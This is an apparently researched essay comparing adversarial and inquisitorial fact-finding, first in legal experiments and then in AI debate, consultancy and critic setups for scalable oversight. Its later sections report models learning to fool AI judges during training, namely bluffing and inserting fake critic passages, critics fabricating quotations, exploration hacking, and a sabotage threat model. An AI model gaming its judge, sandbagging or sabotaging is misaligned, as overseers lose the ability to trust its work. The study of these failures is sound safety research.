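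The researchers made half of the students partisans by telling them to advance one man's interests and saying that their pay depended partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and said that the verdict wouldn't affect their pay. They also told each student which of these roles the other attorney supposedly had. They set the share of facts favouring his side, among those a student bought, at 25%, 50% or 75%.

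Partisans bought significantly more facts than neutrals only when most of what they found was unfavourable. In that condition, partisans facing a neutral bought an average of 24.5 facts, compared with 19.0 for neutrals facing a neutral. Partisans facing another partisan bought 27.5, compared with 21.5 for neutrals facing a partisan.

The roles had a much larger effect on what the students passed on. Lind and colleagues paired individual students and worked out what a judge would have received from both. In the table, the first figure for each pair is the share of facts favouring one side. For mixed pairs, this is the partisan's side.

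| Facts found | Passed on by two neutrals | Passed on by a partisan and a neutral | Passed on by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 | about 50-50 | 60-40 | about 50-50 |
| 25-75 | about 25-75 | 33-67 | about 36-64 |
| 75-25 | about 75-25 | 88-12 | about 64-36 |

For two neutrals or two partisans, the last row is just the row above it seen from the other side.

When the evidence was even, pairing a partisan with an opposing partisan instead of a neutral removed the distortion. When it was lopsided, two partisans distorted it about as much as a partisan and a neutral did, but always in favour of the weaker side. Lind and colleagues attribute this to the extra facts that attorneys with weak cases bought. They see it as some protection against an unlucky draw of evidence, but it also makes a case that really is strong look weaker than it should. If AI systems behaved the same way, a debate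 would make mostly sound work look worse than it is and mostly bad work look better.

In this experiment, pairs in every condition presented the judge with 18 to 20 different facts on average, with no reliable differences between procedures. Partisanship did change the mix of evidence. The result does not support the claim by defenders of the adversarial system that it maximises the chance of bringing out everything relevant.

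The 60-40 figure, however, understates the imbalance when nobody else speaks, because the neutrals also bought facts and passed on the unfavourable ones. The results for individual students allow a rough estimate. Partisans facing a neutral made about 95% of the possible shift towards their own side, so a judge who heard only from them would have received evidence that was 96% to 99% favourable, whether the partisan had found 25% or 75% of the facts to be in his favour. Most of the correction came from having a second source of any kind. With evenly balanced facts, adding a neutral reduced the favourable share from about 98% to 60%, and replacing the neutral with a partisan reduced it by another 10 points. Lind and colleagues never tested a student who knew that nobody would speak for the other side, and such a student might have behaved differently.

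This suggests that a second AI system that honestly reports what it finds could recover much of what is lost without an opponent, and that two honest systems wouldn't need an opponent at all. But the students became neutral because somebody asked them to and took away their stake in the verdict. Developers can't yet rely on an instruction to make an AI system neutral, which is much of the reason for wanting an opponent. An AI system can also make up facts, while the students could only withhold them.

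### Does an opponent make the speaker more honest?

Partisans were slightly less selective when they faced another partisan. On a scale where 1 means passing on only favourable facts and 0 means passing on a fair sample, they averaged about 0.95 against a neutral and 0.85 against a partisan (p below .03). Lind and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that a contest makes people want to win more, and that people who badly want something tend to overestimate how far the facts favour them. The students would then have passed on damaging facts because they mistook them for favourable ones. In support, they report that students who overestimated how favourable the facts were tended to be less selective, with a correlation of -0.60. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, similarly propose that the role of prosecutor or defence counsel may bias how lawyers fit evidence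 together, partly without their noticing.

Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed these experiments in 1977, have a simpler explanation. A partisan who expects the opponent to reveal a damaging fact may prefer to reveal it first, when it will do less harm. Defence lawyers, for example, often ask their own client about his criminal record before the prosecutor can.

If Diamond and Zeisel are right, the mere prospect of an opponent makes a speaker more candid, so a developer might get some of the benefit by challenging only some of an AI system's outputs. If Lind and colleagues are right, the opponent made the students careless, and there is no reason to expect a capable AI system to become careless in the same way. The correlation somewhat favours carelessness, but the experiment can't rule out tactics.

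Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that partisans with weak cases always search harder. Each student had only one case to win or lose, but a busy public defender might give up on a weak case and spend the time on a stronger one. An AI system dividing fixed computing power among many tasks could face the same choice.

### An opponent needs a lead

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) ran laboratory disputes in which one party deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit him. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled how the facts came out, and a referee only listened before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

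The inquisitorial version revealed more and produced more accurate decisions when the fact was entirely private, but the adversarial version did better on both counts when the deserving party had a clue about what his opponent was hiding.

This is probably the most practical of the experimental results. A critic that sees only a finished answer is like the party that had no clue to what the other side was hiding. Giving it the author's logs, drafts and intermediate reasoning would bring it closer to the condition in which having an opponent helped. A copy of the author might also have a kind of clue, since it could guess what it would have hidden in the author's place. That would help it find a flaw the author knows about, but not a mistake that neither of them can see.

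### The same facts in one voice or two

An opponent may matter even without adding facts. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972) prejudiced half of a group of student judges by reading them a series of cases in which similar acts had mostly turned out to be unlawful. All the judges then heard 50 short statements about a tavern fight, 25 suggesting that the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence and 25 suggesting that he had not. Some judges heard one person read all 50, while others heard a prosecutor and a defence counsel read 25 each.

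The number of readers made no significant difference to the unprejudiced judges' verdicts. The prejudiced judges found the defendant guilty more often when one person read everything. The gap was widest when they had heard only the incriminating half. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that judges discount what a partisan tells them but are less critical of a reader who seems balanced.

Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), objected that the experiment did not test inquisitorial procedure, because the students acting as judges only listened in both versions. In continental courts, the judge studies a file on the case and questions the witnesses himself. The students also had to take the statements as true, so their task was more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. The case had no right answer either, and the students who followed their prejudice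 may have been correct. Damaska accepted only that, in close cases, a summary by two sides counteracts a presumption of guilt better than a summary by one person.

That narrower finding is still relevant to a developer reviewing a change he requested. Many AI systems will list the drawbacks of their own recommendations when asked. A reviewer who already wants to approve may give those drawbacks less weight than if a separate critic raised them. This is a guess, since the experiment involved a prejudice against the defendant and evenly balanced facts, and there are usually fewer than 25 good reasons to reject an AI output.

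Damaska also saw a drawback to the continental approach. A judge who leads an inquiry needs a theory of the case to ask sensible questions, and may then be more receptive to answers that fit it. A judge who only listens can keep an open mind for longer, but he may be unable to ask a question he needs answered, and he won't hear anything that both parties prefer to leave out. Such omissions could be a serious problem in debates between AI systems if training has taught both to avoid the same subject.

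Damaska proposed comparing adversarial and inquisitorial procedures by filming a staged crime and listing every fact a viewer could observe. Viewers would then testify under each procedure, and researchers would check the judges' findings against the list. AI researchers can run this kind of test fairly easily because they have plenty of questions with known answers.

### People who know that they heard one side

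A reviewer might try to compensate for a missing opponent by remembering that they have heard only one side. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people can do this. Students read about six legal disputes, some seeing only one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors who had seen both sides' arguments had voted for the plaintiff.

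The researchers repeatedly told students who read only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen more information than they had. Every student also read a background summary that contained all the facts and made the missing arguments easy to predict. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 for those who read only the defendant's and 11.3 for those who read both. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the one-sided averages were further apart, at 12.6 and 7.7.

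Hearing one side also made people more confident. Brenner and colleagues asked the students for a range they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. In the written version, the ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide when students saw one side and 11.1 when they saw both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate, and in some conditions less accurate. A single argument is more coherent than two that conflict, and people seem to mistake coherence for accuracy. The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which is also when a judge most needs to hear from an opponent.

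The bias fell by more than half when some students were asked, before predicting, to rate whether the missing arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between the predictions of those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so a low opinion of it didn't explain the bias. Apparently they hadn't considered it carefully before being asked to rate it.

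A code review tool could show reviewers a similar question before letting them approve a change, which would take only a few seconds. The question would probably help most with matters of judgment, such as whether a new feature justifies the complexity it adds, because a reviewer can imagine what a critic would say. It would help much less with a bug on line 4,000, because the reviewer has to notice the bug first, whereas the students already had every relevant fact and only needed to weigh them properly. The question might also lose its effect with repetition, since people who approve nearly every permission request could easily learn to click through this one.

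## How AI and human judges decide with and without an opponent

Researchers can measure what an opponent adds by giving the same judge the same questions with different amounts of help. The questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right. The judge may see only an AI's answer, the answer with the AI's argument for it (a setup called consultancy), the answer with a single critique, or a full debate in which both sides reply to each other.

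In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the AI debaters could read. Both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues without an opponent. But in this design, an opponent can help just by quoting a passage that the other side left out. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges who could see everything the debaters saw. Debate's gains over consultancy were weak or absent in that setting, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

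### Advocates who can't choose their answer

In most early experiments, the researchers told the AI consultant which answer to defend, and half the time they assigned the wrong one. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 75% of the time, that judge would also be right 75% of the time. Fabien Roger (2024) called this second arrangement open consultancy.

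*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much the choice between debate and consultancy affects human judges' accuracy. The researchers recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers randomly assigned the answer the consultant defended. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

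The consultancy average combines two large effects that cancel out. In the combined subgroup figures from Rahman and colleagues, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant, GPT-4o, defended the truth, and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own answers, their accuracy would be about 70%, as good as debate, with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, and 79% with one that was right 90% of the time. These estimates are probably slightly too high, because an AI that chooses its own answers errs mostly on hard claims, where people may be easier to mislead.

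Assigning answers at random is a reasonable way to test what a deceptive AI could get a judge to accept, but it exaggerates what people lose when they rely on an AI that is trying to be right and usually succeeds. Roger argues that open consultancy can work even with an AI that may be scheming against its users, as long as training makes it argue as convincingly as possible.

### What a single critique adds

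Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, which removes the handicap. In their debates, a stronger AI wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model from the same developer then judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The judge saw the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden text to quote.

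They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for wrong answers and for right answers. The F1 score for wrong answers combines the share of them that the judge rejected with the share of the judge's rejections that were justified. In the Opus pairing below, a judge who accepted every answer would be right 61% of the time but would score only 38 out of 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
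|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points for Gemini, 15.7 for Opus and 14.0 for the larger Qwen pairing (calculated before rounding). The other two pairings showed no significant difference.

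The improvement came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pairing, the published figures imply that about 74 of every 100 programs were right and 26 were wrong. The judge accepted about 70 of the right programs under either method, but it accepted 16 of the wrong ones after consultancy and 9 after debate. Detection probability *s* therefore rose from about 0.38 to 0.67, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 19% to 11%. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. When it saw only an answer, it rejected many correct ones, and adding the critique helped mainly by leading it to accept those.

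Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that benefited, judges gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Further rounds may help more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that an extra reply by the author helped a deliberately weakened judge but not a standard one.

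Adding a second advocate didn't have the same effect as adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second consultant, who independently wrote and defended another answer. The score rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the author's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. In a sample of debates, the judge invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and rejected programs that both the author and the critic considered correct. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and two others, the larger Qwen pairing's consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 77.4, and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points. Telling a weak judge to be suspicious is apparently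 a poor substitute for an opponent, since it can make the judge reject good work without making it better at finding flaws.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, drew two objections from a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments. The first was that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions. The reply gave plain accuracy, which had also risen, by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pairing. The second was that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, so the method is just a grader with extra help. This does limit what the experiment can show about deceptive AI, since such a critic could endorse a lie. It matters less for everyday work, where a developer would want the critic to say when the code is fine.

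### When the critic adds nothing

A common argument for critics is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This was true in every pairing, including the two that gained nothing from debate. The models solved 60% to 74% of problems and scored 76% to 91% when checking answers. In the pairings that gained from debate, the critic was clearly better at checking than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better.

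Elasky and colleagues also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether they had worked through the problem themselves. Judges in the three successful pairings did so in 88% to 100% of the reviewed cases after consultancy and 91% to 100% after debate. For gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate and 16% after a single critique. For the smaller Qwen pairing, it fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate and 25% after a single critique. These judges tended to summarise what each side had said instead. An opponent can therefore reduce checking if the judge treats the critic's opinion as a reason not to check.

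It's hard to know from only five pairings which of these conditions matters, because the pairings that failed one also failed the other. The successful pairings were also the most capable. A further test suggests that the gap between critic and judge matters. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, so that judge and debaters were equally strong. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, which is most of the gain that adding an opponent had produced with the weaker judge. The debate score barely moved, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

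Even judges who work through the problem seem to rely heavily on the critic. In the June update, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics presumably err on harder problems, so deference doesn't explain the whole gap, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepts the critic's verdict without checking it. If so, a single critique leads the judge to trust the critic instead of the author, without making it much better at judging.

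The update also added mathematics problems, where debate looked better than consultancy partly because consultancy made the judge worse. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 75.0 when it saw only the answer, 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. The author's defence had led the judge to accept wrong answers, and debate only undid that harm. A developer in this position could skip the critic and hide the author's explanation from the judge. This is easy to test, but it isn't always a good idea, since the defence helped somewhat on the Gemini puzzles.

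### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People often already have an opinion when they read an AI's answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debate can correct a mistaken opinion. The researchers asked about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge US policy towards them in the 1970s. Participants answered a question, either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers assigned the consultant's answer.

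Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028) but did not change significantly after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). But the debate group started below 50%, so random guessing after reading would also have raised its accuracy. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with so few people, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap of ten points over many more sessions, though, so debate probably does help people more than an advocate with an assigned answer does.

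Both studies also suggest that hearing only one advocate makes people overconfident, as Brenner and colleagues found with one-sided legal arguments. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised confidence without raising accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured how well confidence matched accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a person who always answered "50%" would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their consultancy score was worse than if they had always answered "50%".

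Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study. When the judges were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger AI judges probably already knew most of these facts from training. This doesn't explain Gemma's decline, which they attribute to its weaker ability to evaluate the debaters' arguments.

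People can be poor judges of arguments too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical debates may be less misleading.

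Speaking order had a larger effect than the tricks did. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In AI review, an answer's author nearly always speaks first and a critic second, so if the same effect holds there, reviewers will underrate valid objections. Showing the critique before the author's explanation might help, but none of these studies tested that.

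### Debates that mislead the judge

An opponent can also make judgments worse. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies where debate breaks down. The starkest failure is in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), published three months before the pair's more favourable study. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. In nearly every condition, showing the judge only the answers worked at least as well as either method.

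In half of the conditions, two AI systems each wrote their own solution and the judge could accept both, one or neither. On programming tasks with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, the judge accepted 30% of wrong solutions when it saw only the code, 39% when each AI argued for its solution separately (consultancy), and 90% when they debated. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

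Each debater in these conditions defended its own solution, so neither was really an opponent. Elasky and colleagues abandoned the format after realising that debaters had no incentive to engage with each other when the judge scored each one only on its own answer. This missing incentive can't fully explain why debate lost to consultancy, since debates between one author and one critic also lost in five of eight comparisons. Weak judges are a likely reason for those losses. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate didn't improve its verdicts in either.

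Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, question whether the two AI systems should compete. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its answer. In the alternative, the models worked together to find the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. Weak AI judges averaged 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with debate.

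The 49.2% is about what a judge would get by picking one of the two answers at random, so these judges learned almost nothing from the debates. They did better (57.0%) when they read the two models' separate arguments without any exchange. Differences in setup may explain why this seems to contradict the finding that a second consultant doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues' consultants were different models that had already disagreed, so the judge could tell that one answer was wrong. Elasky and colleagues used two runs of the same model and had the judge rule on each answer separately.

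Collaboration has a serious weakness as a form of oversight, because nobody is left to object once the models agree. The models agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 recorded cases, so it provided almost no independent check. Since its final accuracy was about 62%, the models must have agreed on a wrong answer for more than a third of the questions. Always trusting the better model of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, more than any of the methods achieved. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest. Their stronger judges did slightly better with debate, which fits the evidence that an opponent helps only a judge who can follow the argument.

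### When a missing opponent costs accuracy

A judge accepts more wrong answers without an opponent when a critic could detect errors that the judge would miss and the judge would act on the critic's objections. In the pairings that met both conditions, leaving the critic out led the judge to accept roughly another quarter of all wrong answers. The increase was much smaller when the judge was as capable as the critic, and there was no measurable increase when the judge ignored or couldn't follow the critique. If the only available opponent is a second author promoting its own wrong answer, the judge may do better without one.

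A developer can find out which case applies before deploying a system. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring how well the judge and the critic each classify the same set of answers, and then whether the judge checks the critic's claims. If the critic is clearly better and the judge does check, one critique per answer is probably enough, and providing an opponent this way takes far fewer resources than a full debate. Courts seldom learn which verdicts were right, so they can't run this test on lawyers.

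The test requires answers that have already been verified, so it is easiest to run on code, logic and mathematics and hardest to run on the tasks where people most need help. For research plans or legal advice, a developer would have to assume that a critic's advantage carries over from problems with known answers. The test also measures ordinary mistakes, so a good average score offers little protection against an AI system that deliberately introduces flaws its critic tends to miss.

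## What models learn when only a judge pushes back

A judge's mistakes can do more damage in training than in use, because the model learns to repeat whatever earned a reward. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, a program can supply the reward when the task is a sum or code with tests. But no program can check whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sensible, and people can't read attempts that run to millions of tokens, so developers use an AI judge to grade the work. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

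Suppose a model solves 60% of certain problems when it works them through. The judge accepts every right answer and catches 40% of the wrong ones, so working through a problem earns an average reward of 0.84 (0.60 from right answers plus 0.24 from wrong answers the judge misses). Occasionally the model skips the work and states a wrong answer with great confidence, and the judge catches only 10% of these bluffs. Bluffing then earns 0.90, so training makes it more common. If this continues, the average reward rises from 0.84 to 0.90 while accuracy falls from 60% to zero. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the model sometimes bluffs by chance.

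The judge's average detection probability is therefore a poor guide to how training will go. The lowest value of *s* among the kinds of flaw the model happens to produce matters more. An opponent that exposed half of the bluffs would cut the reward for bluffing to 0.50, and working through the problem would again earn a higher reward.

### Training with and without a critic

Earlier training experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), mainly tested whether practice at debating helps a judge reach the right verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead examined what happens to the model's own answers. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite,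 which was frozen, meaning it did not learn during the experiment. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The model started slightly below that but soon overtook the judge, so for most of the training a weaker AI was grading a stronger one. In the runs with a judge, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results.

In the single-player version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The model's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and critiqued it before the judge voted. The critic earned the share of votes that the solution didn't get. The researchers also trained the model with a program that checked its answers, which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

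Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, the verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% with the answer-checking program, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program.

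Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Developers mostly need an AI judge for tasks where nobody has the right answers. They can't see when accuracy peaks on such tasks, so they don't know when to stop.

To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The solutions therefore changed more slowly, which could explain part of the delay in judge hacking. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the models also learned to write different things. Without a critic, the model began adding passages written as if by the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions had them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became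 more superficial, although only the text it was reading had changed. The model trained against a critic didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Tricks of this kind seem to carry over easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on practice problems and on new ones stayed smaller with the AI judge than with the answer-checking program. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one way of fooling a judge may work on almost any problem, unlike a mathematical skill. If so, a few exploitable tasks in a large training set could affect how the model behaves on all the others.

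The researchers also tried two ways of helping the judge without an opponent. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster judge hacking. Making the model write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell quickly.

### Critics that fool the judge

The critic also has an incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. This is probably because right and wrong solutions both get no reward when the critic always wins, so the model has nothing to learn from. The researchers fixed the problem by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words.

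The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely conceded, because it was rewarded more for objecting. Critics that are free to agree with the author, like those in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, may therefore stop agreeing once a developer trains them to win.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the author had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Kenton and colleagues also describe experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the author's accuracy rose during debate training while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

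The DeepMind team can accept a dishonest critic because it plans to use only the author's solutions. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. This can work because the author still gains by being right, as long as objections to wrong solutions persuade the judge more often than objections to right ones. In one test that supports this, the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the author's accuracy improved about as much as usual. A dishonest critic would be much less useful to someone who reads the critique before deciding whether to merge code.

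It's unclear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside the author did no better than no critic. Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They imitated training by sampling many solutions to each problem and keeping the ones the judge scored highest. On coding problems, doing this without a critic raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy, but selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference. They used only 28 questions, and their method can't reveal tricks that a model learns gradually over many problems. A fixed critic might do well in a short test and still fail in long training, because the author would have more time to find what the critic misses.

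### What makes a judge easy to exploit

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asked whether judge hacking depends on the ability gap between judge and model or on the judge itself. Wang trained two small models on grade-school math problems, with frozen judges and no critic. The table shows results for the smaller model, which has half a billion parameters and started at 33% accuracy.

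| Judge | Accuracy after training | Answers accepted, before and after | *s*, before and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2% | 62%, 100% | 0.57, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68%, 100% | 0.55, 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60%, 91% | 0.55, 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57%, 91% | 0.74, 0.14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 21% | 59%, 94% | 0.73, 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 60%, 88% | 0.72, 0.24 |
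| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47%, 58% | 0.84, 0.53 |

The last column follows from Wang's figures for how often each judge accepted wrong answers, at a threshold that initially let through 80% of right ones.

Every judge here was larger than the model it graded, some about 16 times larger, but the model still learned to get more wrong answers accepted by all of them. With the 3B Qwen judge, at least 42% of accepted answers were wrong before training and at least 72% afterwards. A developer who measured *s* only at the start would have found 0.74 and missed its later fall to 0.14.

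The damage was smaller with judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began (a correlation of -0.69 across 12 pairings of model and judge). Judge size alone predicted the damage poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with values of *s* from 0.11 to 0.53. The evidence on how quickly models fooled their judges is weaker. In one planned comparison, the model fooled its judge 3.5 times sooner in the pairing where the judge had the larger advantage, the opposite of what the gap explanation predicts. But Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

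Rewarding correct answers directly didn't detectably improve this small model either, and its accuracy stayed about the same. So the judges don't explain its failure to improve, but they do seem to have caused the falls in accuracy. The larger model gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded correct answers but had no detectable gain with any judge.

Most of the wrong answers that were accepted looked like ordinary solutions. In one, the model correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted it. A critic could have pointed out this error in one line, though Wang didn't test critics. His judges also had to answer yes or no without reasoning first, and a judge that worked through the sum might have caught the error.

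### The argument that honesty can last

If training against a critic does make a model more honest, the honesty still has to last after the developer drops the critic. Buhl and her co-authors set four conditions for this, which form a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting). In their setting, a research agent works in a sealed-off data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

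The argument begins with the training game, which must reward honesty enough that only a small share of answers are wrong when both sides play as well as they can. Developers can't check this directly, because people can't reliably answer the questions. Buhl therefore compares debate with an imaginary process that follows up every possible argument and has a judge rule on each. The developer must argue that this process reaches true conclusions and that debate reaches nearly the same ones. This could fail if human judges share a bias, or if good research judgment is hard to defend step by step. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl had in mind, by training language models on it. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

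The model must also explore enough to find the best strategy. If it never tries a strong counterargument, it is never rewarded for one. A model might even avoid some arguments deliberately so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. One possible check is to keep training the critic while leaving the author unchanged. If the author's reward hardly drops, that is some evidence that the critic wasn't holding back. Buhl says nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in small experiments that weak judges and longer debates can make deliberate underperformance slower to remove.

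Next, training has to continue during use. Debate covers every answer and action, and the developer regularly retrains the model with the same rewards, so the model has the same reason to be honest after deployment. The finished paper must also win several debates in a row before anyone uses it. This partly answers an objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which criticises alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to the whole life of a system.

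Finally, the setting must tolerate single errors. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions before the reset, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions, the chance of reaching ten is less than 1 in 10,000, but if it requires only one, the chance is 87%. A model that saved its bad actions for one occasion could do far more damage at the same average rate. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to coordinate sabotage across several runs, but Buhl notes that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

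Buhl and her co-authors don't think the whole argument is strong with current techniques.

### When the model can tell that nobody will object

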